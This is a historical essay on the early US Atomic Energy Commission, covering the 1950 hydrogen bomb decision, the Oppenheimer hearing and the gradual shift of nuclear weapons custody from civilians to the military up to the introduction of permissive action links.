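The Atomic Energy Commission took over the atomic program from the Army on 1 January 1947. In its first seven years, elected officials were much more involved in the largest atomic decisions than they had been during the war, but voters still learned of most of these decisions late or not at all. The biggest was Truman's decision in January 1950 to work on a hydrogen bomb, which he made against the advice of the Commission's chairman and its scientific advisers.

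### The handover

David Lilienthal, the first chairman, told senators he had no scientific background worth mentioning. Of the other four commissioners, only the physicist Robert Bacher had worked at Los Alamos. Sumner Pike was a businessman, William Waymack edited a newspaper, and Lewis Strauss was a banker and reserve admiral.

The Commission kept much of the wartime system, including the Army's practice of paying companies and universities to run its plants and laboratories. General Electric, which had replaced DuPont at Hanford, stayed there, and the Commission inherited Groves's promise to build the company a new laboratory. The founders of Brookhaven, a research laboratory on Long Island, knew that Groves had little confidence in his successors, so they negotiated a contract with the Army before the handover. According to the Department of Energy's *Research*, the Commission had to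 do little more than sign it and provide the money.

The scientific advisers also came from the wartime programme. In *Atomic Shield*, the official history of these years, Hewlett and Duncan (1972) point out that every member of the General Advisory Committee had taken part in it, unlike most of the commissioners and their staff. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Conant and Fermi were members. Within weeks, the Secretary of War even brought back Groves, appointing him to the Military Liaison Committee despite Lilienthal's warning that this might reopen old controversies. Keeping the same people helped keep the plants running, but it left most of the commissioners dependent on those they were supposed to direct.

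### Lilienthal's confirmation

The Senate had to confirm Lilienthal, though it had never voted on Groves. The Joint Committee's senators, chaired by Bourke Hickenlooper, opened hearings on 27 January 1947. Kenneth McKellar, a Tennessee Democrat who was not on the committee, did much of the questioning. Lilienthal had once stopped him from controlling appointments at the Tennessee Valley Authority. McKellar accused Lilienthal of communist sympathies and pointed out that Lilienthal's parents came from a part of Europe by then under Russian domination. Robert Taft, a leading Republican, did more damage by calling Lilienthal too "soft" on communism and Soviet Russia.

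The committee approved Lilienthal by eight votes to one on 10 March. The full Senate approved him by 50 to 31 on 9 April, according to notes published by the Department of Energy. By then, the commissioners had been legally responsible for the programme for over three months without knowing whether they would keep their jobs.

The hearings made Lilienthal, the head of the atomic programme, answer to elected politicians in public, which had never happened during the war. But the senators heard weeks of testimony about his loyalty and his record in Tennessee, and very little about how many bombs the country needed.

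### Who knew how many bombs there were

The President and the commissioners knew the size of the stockpile, but the Joint Committee did not, at first largely by its own choice. Vandenberg began the hearings by insisting that the Commission withhold nothing from Congress or the military, but the next day he said he hoped that the committee's members "would never know any of the atomic secrets." McMahon reserved his right to any information he thought he needed. Not knowing the number kept members from leaking it, but also from judging whether the stockpile was too large or too small.

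In April 1949 Oppenheimer told the committee he regretted that the public could not debate the size of the stockpile. He was not sure that even the armed forces had enough information to draw up sound war plans. McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, was still asking for the figures that September. Hewlett and Duncan had seen all the evidence on weapon requirements but could not print the numbers in their 1972 history.

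The first Soviet atomic test showed that the Joint Committee could not rely on its legal right to be "fully and currently informed". By 20 September 1949, about 300 people knew that American aircraft had detected the explosion. Lilienthal urged Truman to announce it, but Truman wanted to wait, partly because Britain had just devalued the pound. The commissioners kept the news from the committee while he decided. Truman told McMahon on 22 September, and the other members heard the next morning, just before the public did.

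### Hickenlooper's charge of mismanagement

In May 1949 Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and demanded his resignation. The Commission had recently overspent at Hanford and awarded a fellowship to a communist student. In February, staff at Argonne, its laboratory near Chicago, had also noticed that a bottle containing 289 grams of uranium was missing, but the Commission took 79 days to tell McMahon. It eventually recovered all but about four grams.

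The Joint Committee held hearings from 26 May to 25 August. The majority cleared Lilienthal in an 87-page report and praised the growing stockpile, though the committee did not know how large it was. Hickenlooper replied in a three-page minority report, based on secret information, that the Commission should have made more progress on weapons.

The inquiry made officials explain failures, including the delay over the uranium. But secrecy limited what they could discuss in the open, so the public heard at length about one bottle of uranium without learning how many bombs the country had. Lilienthal won, but the hearings exhausted him, and he submitted his resignation to Truman in November.

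### From watching the programme to pressing for more

McMahon had defended Lilienthal, but he wanted a much larger arsenal. In July 1949 he wrote to Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson that atomic bombing was now the country's first line of defence. He argued that the country could therefore never have enough bombs, whatever the size of its stockpile. After the Soviet test, the committee's staff director, William Borden, called for a substantially larger arsenal and for a hydrogen bomb carried by a nuclear-powered aircraft. The committee's leaders, whose job was to oversee the Commission, were now complaining that it was doing too little.

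The commissioners could not properly examine the military's case for more bombs. In 1949 Truman asked Johnson, Lilienthal and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to review a plan to expand the plants. Their report accepted, without explanation, the number of weapons the Joint Chiefs said they needed. Johnson held that the Commission, as the "producer" of weapons, should not help the military "consumer" decide what it required. Truman approved the expansion on 19 October. The Act gave him the decision, but neither the Commission nor the State Department had seen the evidence behind the military's figures when they advised him.

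### How the hydrogen bomb became an issue

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. The design under discussion in 1949, known as the Super, would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. It would probably also need tritium, an even heavier form that ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors. If ignition worked, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by including more deuterium, which was cheap.

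Los Alamos had studied the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, since the war. On 5 October 1949 Strauss sent Lilienthal a memorandum urging a "quantum jump" that would restore the American lead over the Soviet Union. The same day he raised it with Sidney Souers, the National Security Council's executive secretary, who found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman wanted the question brought to him quickly. The next day Wendell Latimer, a chemist at Berkeley, warned Ernest Lawrence that the Soviet Union would try to build such a weapon first. Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez decided to press for the Super in Washington. On the way they stopped at Los Alamos to see the physicist Edward Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, who urged them to ask for a reactor that could make tritium. In Washington they had lunch with McMahon.

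### The advisers' case against a crash programme

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met at the end of October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden but had written that he would need good arguments before he could oppose the Super. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the meeting that the weapon's main advantage would be psychological.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted more fissionable material and more atomic bombs for battlefield use, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super. The theory was still very uncertain, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. But the members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, so technical doubts alone do not explain their refusal.

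Their other main reason was that the bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it only against military targets. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, said the United States should never produce it. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the existing atomic bombs would be just as effective in retaliation. They also thought the country could set an example of limiting war by holding back. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing," but they wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

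The point about retaliation was strong. Paul Fine, a physicist on the Commission's staff, later calculated that unless the Supers were very large, fission bombs made with the same materials and plants could devastate nearly as great an area. The hope of setting an example was weaker, because the six gave no reason to think Stalin would follow it, and Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi's pledge would at least have tested Soviet intentions. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct.

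The advisers had not always held these views. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi had all supported work on the Super between 1947 and the Soviet test. Someone could support research and still oppose a crash programme, but that support is hard to reconcile with saying that nobody should ever build the bomb.

McMahon complained that the scientists had gone far beyond their competence by raising moral and political objections. Yet in 1945 the Interim Committee had accepted Oppenheimer and Fermi's equally political advice to use the atomic bomb. Complaints about scientists giving political advice seem to have depended partly on what they advised.

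### A divided Commission

On 9 November 1949 Lilienthal sent Truman a memorandum from all five commissioners (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). They wrote that the Commission normally took responsibility for new types of weapon itself, after consulting the Defense Department. But they thought they had a duty to put this decision before the President, because the weapon was so destructive and the choice had such wide implications. By contrast, Los Alamos had apparently consulted nobody senior in Washington in 1943 before giving priority to a bomb suited to attacking cities.

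Lilienthal, Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. Lilienthal feared that developing it would strengthen a false belief that atomic weapons offered cheap and easy security. Smyth argued that the government could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to proceed at full speed.

Strauss and Gordon Dean, McMahon's former law partner, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed and the Defense Department agreed, they favored building the bomb. Dean thought that publicly renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. By the end of November, Strauss was urging Truman to develop the weapon at the highest priority.

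### Pressure from Congress and the military

McMahon wrote Truman a 5,000-word letter on 21 November. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and warned that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the Super first. The Joint Chiefs told Johnson that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not.

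Truman again turned to Johnson, Acheson and Lilienthal for advice. Johnson and his deputy for atomic energy argued that the choice was purely technical. Lilienthal replied that the whole purpose and course of mankind depended on it. Lilienthal was surely right that the decision was political, since the main disagreement was over which risks to accept. The Defense Department also made the technical side hard to study, because it gave the Commission almost none of its own estimates of the weapon's military value, even though it had full access to the Commission's information.

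The scientific advisers had no chance to answer the military's criticism of their report. The Joint Chiefs completed a rebuttal in January 1950, and Lilienthal wanted to send it to Oppenheimer, but Truman regarded it as confidential advice to himself, so only the commissioners could see it. The Joint Committee discussed the rebuttal with Bradley on 20 January. When it questioned the commissioners a week later, Smyth and Pike admitted that they had opposed the Super in November but would not say what they thought now.

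### The decision of 31 January 1950

R. Gordon Arneson, once the Interim Committee's secretary and now at the State Department, drafted the recommendation to Truman. It proposed that the Commission find out whether the weapon was feasible and that Truman put off deciding whether to produce it in quantity. When the three advisers met on 31 January, Johnson had the part about putting off production removed, and Acheson did not resist. Lilienthal said that civilian control would mean little unless civilians could examine the military's assumptions. Acheson found little to disagree with, but thought the pressure from Congress was too strong to delay a decision.

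They saw Truman at about 12:35 and left within ten minutes. Truman interrupted Lilienthal to say that a quiet examination might have been possible earlier, but there was now so much excitement that he had no choice. In a letter that day, he directed the Commission to determine whether the bomb was technically feasible (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). The Commission and the Defense Department would together set the scale and pace of the work.

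Truman also ordered Acheson and Johnson to review the country's aims in peace and war. The resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, quotes an earlier warning that a decision to test feasibility might prejudge the more fundamental choices. Lilienthal had wanted such a review before the decision. The plan for the review left out the Commission's chairman, partly because the Commission would have to keep the Joint Committee informed, a duty Congress had created to make the Commission accountable.

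### How many took part and what the public knew

About 39 people had a formal part in the decision: Truman, Acheson, Johnson, the five commissioners, their nine scientific advisers, the four Joint Chiefs, and the 18 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy listed in its later staff study of the bomb (1950). Aides, officers and other scientists perhaps brought the total involved to a hundred. In 1945 the Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel had only 12 members between them.

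The public first heard about the Super when Senator Edwin Johnson carelessly mentioned it on a New York television programme on 1 November 1949, while accusing scientists of leaking secrets. The *Washington Post* reported his remark on 18 November, and Truman told McMahon and the Attorney General to stop the leaks. The dispute did not reach the front page of the *New York Times* until 17 January 1950, two weeks before the decision.

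Several people on both sides had wanted more openness. The General Advisory Committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, and McMahon urged Truman to take the question to the public. The commissioners warned that without a statement from Truman, the debate would be based on leaks and conjecture. Truman instead announced the decision after he had made it and barred officials from releasing more information without his approval. Newspaper readers knew by then that officials disagreed about a much larger bomb, but they could not read the advisers' arguments because the government kept most of the committee's report secret until 1974.

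### The hearing against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer's earlier associations had worried the Commission from the start. In March 1947, as the Senate committee voted on Lilienthal, the commissioners were meeting privately to discuss an FBI file on Oppenheimer. His brother had been a communist, and his wife had a radical background. Conant and Bush assured them that Groves had known this when he chose Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos, and the Commission kept him as an adviser.

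In November 1953 Borden, who had left the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Strauss, who had opposed Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb, was now chairman of the Commission. Its General Manager, Kenneth Nichols, formerly Groves's deputy, drew up the charges, which included Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb.

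A three-member board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. In the transcript printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that he had not meant his opposition to be unqualified or permanent. The Commission's lawyer then read him the statement that nobody should ever produce the bomb, and he conceded that it was against the whole programme, not just a crash effort. He also admitted lying to Army security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union.

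The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed four to one on 29 June, with Smyth dissenting. Strauss wrote for the majority that the decision rested on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his opinions about the bomb. The lie was a legitimate concern, but Groves had known about it and kept him on. The Commission seems unlikely to have reopened such old evidence against an adviser who had supported the Super. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

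Later advisers could see from the hearing that losing an argument might end a career. The Commission published the transcript in June 1954, which gave the public its first detailed account of the 1949 debate, a result Strauss probably did not intend.

### Whether civilian control made a difference

One view is that civilian control led to the same arms race that Army control would have. Hewlett and Duncan describe the Commission's aims shifting from peaceful uses of atomic energy to an expanding arsenal, and the Commission spent most of its budget on military work for two decades. A chairman opposed the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, but could not stop its development. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, using a design based on new ideas from Los Alamos in early 1951.

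This evidence shows that civilian control did not bring restraint, but not that it failed. Truman, McMahon and most of the Joint Committee wanted the hydrogen bomb, and they answered to voters. A more open debate might have led to the same decision, especially so soon after the Soviet test.

The government did change how it made such decisions. In 1945 nobody formally asked Truman whether to use the atomic bomb, and he saw neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition. In 1949 the commissioners put the question of the Super to him before work on it had gone far, and sent him their advisers' dissent in full. He had nearly three months to consider it. This was probably the strongest test of the new arrangement, apart from the long dispute over who should hold the finished bombs. The arrangement gave an elected President a real choice. It did much less for voters, who could hold Truman responsible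 for the decision but could not see the reasons against it.

### The end of the Commission and the Joint Committee

Congress abolished the Commission in an October 1974 law that took effect the following January. The main complaint was that the Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe. Congress gave reactor licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and weapons production went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, because after the 1973 oil crisis the government also wanted one agency to develop every source of energy.

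The Joint Committee lasted until August 1977. Critics made a similar complaint about it, that it could not oversee an industry it was trying to build up, and also objected to one committee having so much power over a single subject. With the Commission gone, Congress divided most of the Joint Committee's work on civilian nuclear power among its ordinary committees.

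## Possession of the weapons from 1947 to today

From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held every American atomic bomb, although the armed forces would have had to drop them. Truman and Eisenhower reversed this between 1950 and 1961 through a series of small decisions, most of them secret and none requiring a new law. By 1961 the military held about nine-tenths of a vastly larger stockpile. The President still claimed the sole right to order the weapons' use, but he now relied on written rules, and later on locks inside the weapons, to stop anyone else from using them.

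### Custody as a control on use

Since August 1945, Truman's control over atomic attacks had rested on a spoken order. "The President and the Bomb" explains that the Commission's custody of the bombs reinforced that control physically, because officers did not have the bombs and so could not drop them.

The Commission applied its secrecy rules strictly to the armed services. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that even the empty bomb casings were restricted data, so servicemen needed a full FBI investigation before they could look at one, let alone practise with it.

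In April 1947 the United States had only about 13 atomic weapons. None were assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them. When officials briefed Truman on the stockpile on 3 April, they left the number of weapons blank in the written report, and Lilienthal told him the figure aloud. Truman was shocked, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). An attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks to launch, regardless of who had custody of the weapons.

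The Commission's physical control of the weapons was also weaker than its legal control. By 1950 servicemen were doing most of the inspection and maintenance at the storage sites under the Commission's supervision. At one of them, Site Baker, 11 Commission employees worked among about 500 military personnel, about 200 of whom provided security. The Commission's employees could not have stopped the military from taking the bombs, but a commander who took them would have had to break the law openly and could not have excused it as a misunderstanding of his orders.

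### Releasing a bomb in 1948

If Truman had decided on an atomic attack in mid-1948, he would have directed the Commission to deliver the weapons. The Commission would have notified its field office, which would have notified the custodians at the storage sites. Meanwhile, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal would have alerted the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint unit that handled the military's side of atomic work. Groves had commanded the unit until he retired that February, and his former deputy, Kenneth Nichols, took over.

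The custodians would have signed over the fissionable cores and the other parts of each bomb. The Project's teams would have assembled the bombs and delivered them to the Air Force, which would have flown them to an overseas base in modified B-29 bombers and attacked from there.

The handover could have been quick. In 1953 the Commission estimated that an order would reach a storage site 12 minutes after the President acted, though the Defense Department thought this assumed ideal conditions. Assembling the bombs took much longer. Early in 1948 only two teams could do the work, and each needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb, so thirty bombs would have taken between 15 and 23 days. General George Kenney, head of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, warned that year that it might take five days to get one loaded bomber into the air and thirty days for a full group to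 attack.

Most of this delay would have remained even if the Air Force had owned the bombs. The officers replied that handling real weapons would make their crews faster. This was fair, but the Commission could let them practise without giving up custody, and had already begun to do so. By mid-April the two sides had agreed on procedures for an emergency transfer and had sped up the training of military technicians.

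### The military asks for the bombs

The Military Liaison Committee asked for custody of the bombs in November 1947, arguing that the services had to be ready to use them at all times. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. He also wanted his own specialists to keep inspecting them, because they might notice improvements that a soldier would miss. The Commission's scientific advisers agreed in February 1948 that there were good technical reasons to wait.

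Forrestal then reorganised the committee under a civilian, Donald Carpenter, a former vice-president of Remington Arms. In May Carpenter watched military technicians work in New Mexico and concluded that they could do everything except the inspections aimed at improving the design. He proposed giving the services custody and letting the Commission's experts visit the weapons. Nichols drafted the supporting memorandum, which argued for unity of command. Authority should run "straight and clean" from the President to the units that would fight, it argued, because dividing responsibility for a task between two authorities invited confusion.

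That is a good rule for winning battles, but it gives no reason to want a check on starting them. Separate custody was useful because two organisations had to act before anyone could use a bomb, which was also why Nichols disliked it. The fact that one of them was civilian mattered less than the argument suggested. Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, was a civilian too, and a 1947 law barred anyone from his post who had been on active duty as a regular officer in the previous ten years. Giving him the bombs would still have been civilian control in the strict sense, but it would have removed the need for a second organisation to act.

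Lilienthal rejected Carpenter's proposal on 18 June, but a week later he conceded that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases. The Soviet Union had just blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. Within days Truman sent B-29s to England and West Germany, but their bombs stayed in the United States.

### The meeting of 21 July 1948

Forrestal took the request to Truman at the White House on 21 July, four weeks into the blockade. He made four arguments (Wellerstein 2025). Divided control, he said, created an "unreasonable risk of mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack. The men who would use the weapon had to know it well, which required constantly inspecting and handling it. The services could store bombs in the best places for prompt delivery once the President approved their use. Finally, military experience with the weapons would improve later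 designs.

The third argument was the strongest, as Lilienthal's own concession about overseas bases shows. The first was weaker in 1948 than it later became, because the Soviet Union did not yet have an atomic bomb for a surprise attack. Military technicians were already getting much of the experience called for in the second argument, and Bradbury had argued the opposite of the fourth.

The presentation went badly. Forrestal's deputy began reading a dense letter aloud, and when he wanted to go on to the accompanying papers, Truman snapped, "I can read." Lilienthal, who had brought the other four commissioners, said little about technical matters and told Truman that custody was a question of national policy and of civilian versus military control. Truman chuckled when Lilienthal added that advising him on the bomb would be like teaching a grandmother to spin, since he had thought more about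 it than any other living man.

Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, then compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves by listening to his salesmen. He mentioned a Los Alamos scientist who did not think the country ought to use the bomb. Truman replied that he didn't either, unless absolutely necessary. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said. He said it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people," so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, objected that 98 per cent of the money spent on atomic energy had gone on weapons, which made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Truman closed the meeting by saying, "This is no time to be juggling an atom bomb around."

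These remarks come from the diary of Lilienthal, who was one of the two parties to the dispute. Forrestal's note, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), is much drier and omits the women and children, but it records Truman saying that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. The two accounts are compatible, and the remark in the diary resembles what Wallace heard Truman tell the cabinet in August 1945. Truman had also said something similar to Forrestal the week before, telling him he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

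Truman told his cabinet two days later that he had refused. On 24 July he announced publicly that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities." In his formal reply to Forrestal he also cited the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the state of the world. Yet according to Forrestal, Truman said he might reconsider the question after the November election. That suggests he was thinking of voters as well as principle, and answering to voters was part of the case for leaving the choice to him.

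### NSC-30

Truman had decided who would hold the bombs, but he had not answered Royall's question from May about who could order their use. Royall also worried that some people were questioning on moral grounds whether the country should use atomic weapons at all, while the services were planning on the assumption that it would.

In September 1948, the National Security Council responded with NSC-30, which gave Royall only part of what he wanted. The services were to plan for atomic war, and the President would decide on use "when he considers such decision to be required." The Council declined to say in advance whether or in what circumstances the United States would use the bomb. It argued that if a public debate gave the Soviet Union even slight reason to doubt American willingness to use the bomb, the debate might provoke the aggression the bomb was meant to deter. Wellerstein describes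 Truman's approval as tacit. A few days later, Truman attended a briefing on storage facilities in Britain that would save ten days in an emergency. He told military leaders there that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb, but that he would if necessary.

NSC-30 also called for both political and military judgement in choosing targets. In June 1945, the Interim Committee had called the final selection of the target essentially a military decision. In practice, officers still drew up the target lists, but the change gave a President grounds to ask about them.

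The new policy made it easier for the President to hand over the weapons, though nobody seems to have intended this. As long as his authority depended on possession, giving them up would have weakened it. Once a document reserved the decision to him, he could hand them over and still say that nothing important had changed.

### From bomb parts to whole bombs

Because the core was still separate, a President could give the military most of a bomb without giving it a working weapon. On 14 June 1950, eleven days before the Korean War began, Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 bombs to the military for training, without their cores. After the war broke out that summer, he let the military store more bombs without cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. This saved a great deal of transport, because the heavy parts were already near the bombers and a fast aircraft could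 bring the cores from the United States, where the Commission kept them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked for complete weapons in the spring of 1951. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow learned of the request and telephoned the White House. Truman invited him over on 6 April but had already decided to approve it. According to Y-12's *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*, Truman told Dean that Chinese and Soviet forces were building up near Korea and might drive the Americans out altogether. Truman made the decision without the Commission's advice. The law allowed this, although the Commission had existed for four years partly to advise on such questions.

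The transfer covered nine bombs, which went to an Air Force unit on Guam in late June. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff and a nephew of the senator, his personal representative for their custody. Dean had the impression that Truman would consult the Commission and the State Department before using them. In 1961, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* gave the White House a summary of the Commission's own account of the dispute, which quotes Dean calling the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the reserve. But Dean had told the Military Liaison Committee in March 1951 that the Commission's custody was already an empty concept because the military did so much of the work.

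That same spring, the Commission and the Military Liaison Committee jointly proposed transferring enough cores to match all the parts already overseas. The Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as "untimely" and did not explain why.

### The agreement of September 1952

By December 1951 the Joint Chiefs wanted a general rule instead of case-by-case transfers, and Truman approved such a rule on 10 September 1952. The National Security Council's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* gave the Defense Department custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside the country as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness." The Atomic Energy Commission would keep the rest.

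The agreement made clear that having a weapon did not by itself permit anyone to use it. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) note that the Commission had strongly objected to an earlier, vaguer version. If the President decided on an attack, he would authorise the Secretary of Defense to carry it out, under whatever conditions the President set. Although the Commission was losing possession of the bombs, its chairman sat with the Secretaries of State and Defense on the three-member committee that would advise the President on their use.

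The agreement's wording, however, set no limit on custody. Almost any number of weapons could be necessary for "military readiness," and the officers who wanted them were best placed to say how many. Truman read the agreement narrowly. He did not think the services had shown a need to spread even the coreless bombs much more widely, and he worried about political instability in some of the countries they proposed. He left office in January 1953 without releasing any further complete weapons.

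Accounts of how many weapons the military had at that point differ. Wellerstein wrote in 2012 that the stockpile was about 1,000 and that all but "a few dozen" were in the Commission's hands. The President and the Bomb, to which he also contributes, states that Truman never transferred more than nine. The stockpile grew from 832 in mid-1952 to 1,161 a year later, so the total is not in dispute. The figure of nine is better because it comes from a year-by-year count in an official study, whereas the Pentagon's history of custody, the main source for the 2012 account, refers only to "a small number." Counting bombs without cores would not explain "a few dozen" either, because the services had well over a hundred of those.

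### Eisenhower's transfers

Eisenhower applied the 1952 agreement much more generously. On 20 June 1953 he let the military have a core for every coreless bomb it kept on ships or in places where the United States needed no other government's permission. In December 1954 he approved a plan to spread complete weapons to bases at home and abroad "to the extent required by military readiness." The table gives the official counts for 30 June of selected years and an estimate for January 1961.

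| Year | Total weapons | Held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 438 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,161 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 2,280 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 5,828 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 12,305 | 8,337 | 68% |
| 1961 | about 18,000 | about 16,000 | about 90% |

The Commission was divided over the December 1954 plan. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, advised Eisenhower that the Commission should keep custody of the dispersed weapons, even on military bases. But the Commission agreed with the Secretary of Defense that custody should pass to his department. It resisted handing over only the largest hydrogen bombs, and in August 1955 Eisenhower left it in charge of every weapon more powerful than 600,000 tons of TNT, about thirty times the force of the Nagasaki bomb.

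This produced an awkward arrangement in which civilian custodians lived on air bases and travelled with cores by ship and aircraft. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, complained to Strauss in April 1956 that a civilian on a warship, "however well disguised," might tell a spy what the ship was carrying. He added that a bomber leaving a threatened base with an incomplete bomb would have to land again before it could attack. Although civilian custody was meant to keep the weapons from the military, the Commission agreed in June that military officers could act as its custodians on ships and in transit. From February 1957 officers did so at every dispersed site, and the weapons they guarded could include hydrogen bombs.

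Eisenhower ended the pretence of civilian custody in February 1959 by transferring all the dispersed weapons, large and small, to the military. The Commission kept only a central reserve. After 1960 the Joint Chiefs could order it to release that reserve too, once a senior commander had declared a defence emergency.

Truman announced in July 1948 that he would not give the military custody of the weapons, but voters could not follow the later reversal of that decision. Anyone who relied on public statements might still have believed that civilians held the bombs. Eisenhower personally signed each authorisation, and his staff left the numbers out of the letters and kept them in a separate key. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, however, heard about the 1959 transfer before it took effect.

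### Authority given in advance

Planners in the 1950s expected that an attack might begin with very little warning. In a letter of March 1956, the Department of Defense (1956) told Eisenhower that a practice alert the previous June had revealed possible serious delays in transferring weapons, even though the officials involved were not under attack. The department wanted an automatic transfer procedure, and assured him that a transfer did not "in any way imply authority to use the weapons."

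Under the resulting memorandum between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, a local commander could present a signed certificate that the head of continental air defence had declared an alert. The Commission's custodian then had to release every finished weapon in his care at once, without waiting for a code word or for anyone to reach the President.

Eisenhower also approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. This kind of presidential order, which takes effect only if certain conditions arise, is often called predelegation. In 1957 he extended it to let field commanders use nuclear weapons in some other situations without asking him.

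There was a serious reason for this. If a Soviet attack killed the President or cut him off, forces that could act only on his order might never act, and an enemy who knew this would have more reason to strike first. Air defence was the easiest case to justify, because the targets were incoming bombers and there would be only minutes to respond. But the Defense Department's assurance had lost much of its meaning. In an air attack, the officer who declared the alert would start the transfer of the weapons, and Eisenhower's standing approval would allow their use, so a military judgement could remove both safeguards, which had once been separate.

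*The President and the Bomb* points out that predelegation gave commanders more freedom but left the President as the legal source of authority. That is correct, and it also shows that legal authority is a poor guide to who would actually decide. Eisenhower's predelegation orders at least required an emergency before commanders could act, unlike the strike order of July 1945.

### Why separate custody ended

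Wellerstein attributes the change to three causes rather than a single decision. The Soviet Union acquired the bomb, so speed seemed more important. Later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal had. Weapons also came to have sealed cores, which technicians could not remove, so it was no longer practical for one agency to hold the core and another the rest.

The dates suggest that sealed designs did not start the shift to military custody, though they made it hard to reverse. The military had a third of the stockpile by mid-1955, when the weapons involved still had removable cores. The Pentagon's history first mentions sealed weapons among the approved transfers in 1959, at the end of the process.

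Wellerstein goes further and argues that the designers could have preserved separate custody if it had been the priority. Some evidence from Europe supports him. American custodians there kept the arming plugs for sealed weapons. The plug, like the core in earlier weapons, was a removable part without which the weapon could not explode. Civilian custodians could in principle have kept the plugs for American weapons too, but this would have caused delays, especially for air-defence missiles, and required a very large staff. The armed forces wanted enormous numbers of weapons, and 11 civilians per site would have been too few to manage them. In the mid-1950s an Army general told the Joint Committee that his service alone needed 151,000.

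The commissioners did resist less, but this was probably a secondary cause. Strauss objected in 1954, and the Commission opposed giving up the hydrogen bombs. According to the summary that Belk forwarded, the Commission made no concerted effort to resist after the spring of 1956. But even a determined Commission could only advise, because the Act let the President transfer whatever he liked. Dean had no more success in 1951 than Strauss had later.

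The remaining explanations are the Soviet threat and the two Presidents' different responses to it. Truman knew about the Soviet bomb for more than three years and still released only nine weapons. Eisenhower faced a growing Soviet force and hydrogen bombs, but he also trusted the armed forces more and planned to rely on nuclear weapons to save money. Both Presidents acted under the same law, which left the choice to them.

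### Locks in place of custodians

The weakness of military possession first became apparent among the allies. By early 1960 the American commander in Europe had allowed some allied air forces to keep two aircraft in each squadron on 15-minute alert, in some cases with American nuclear bombs loaded. An American custodian stood guard on the ground. Representative Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's acting chairman, accepted that the United States still had possession while the aircraft was parked, but not "after the wheels are up." After takeoff, only the pilot's obedience would prevent him from using the bomb.

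Members of the Joint Committee inspected the European bases late in 1960 and came back alarmed, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons stationed there. The lock, called a permissive action link, is a coded switch that interrupts the circuits needed to arm the weapon. Because it is inside the weapon, it works even where a guard cannot go. Without the code that closes the switch, a pilot cannot set off a nuclear explosion from the cockpit. The early versions were fairly simple mechanical or electromechanical locks. Later ones are electronic, sit deep inside the weapon, and disable it after a few wrong codes.

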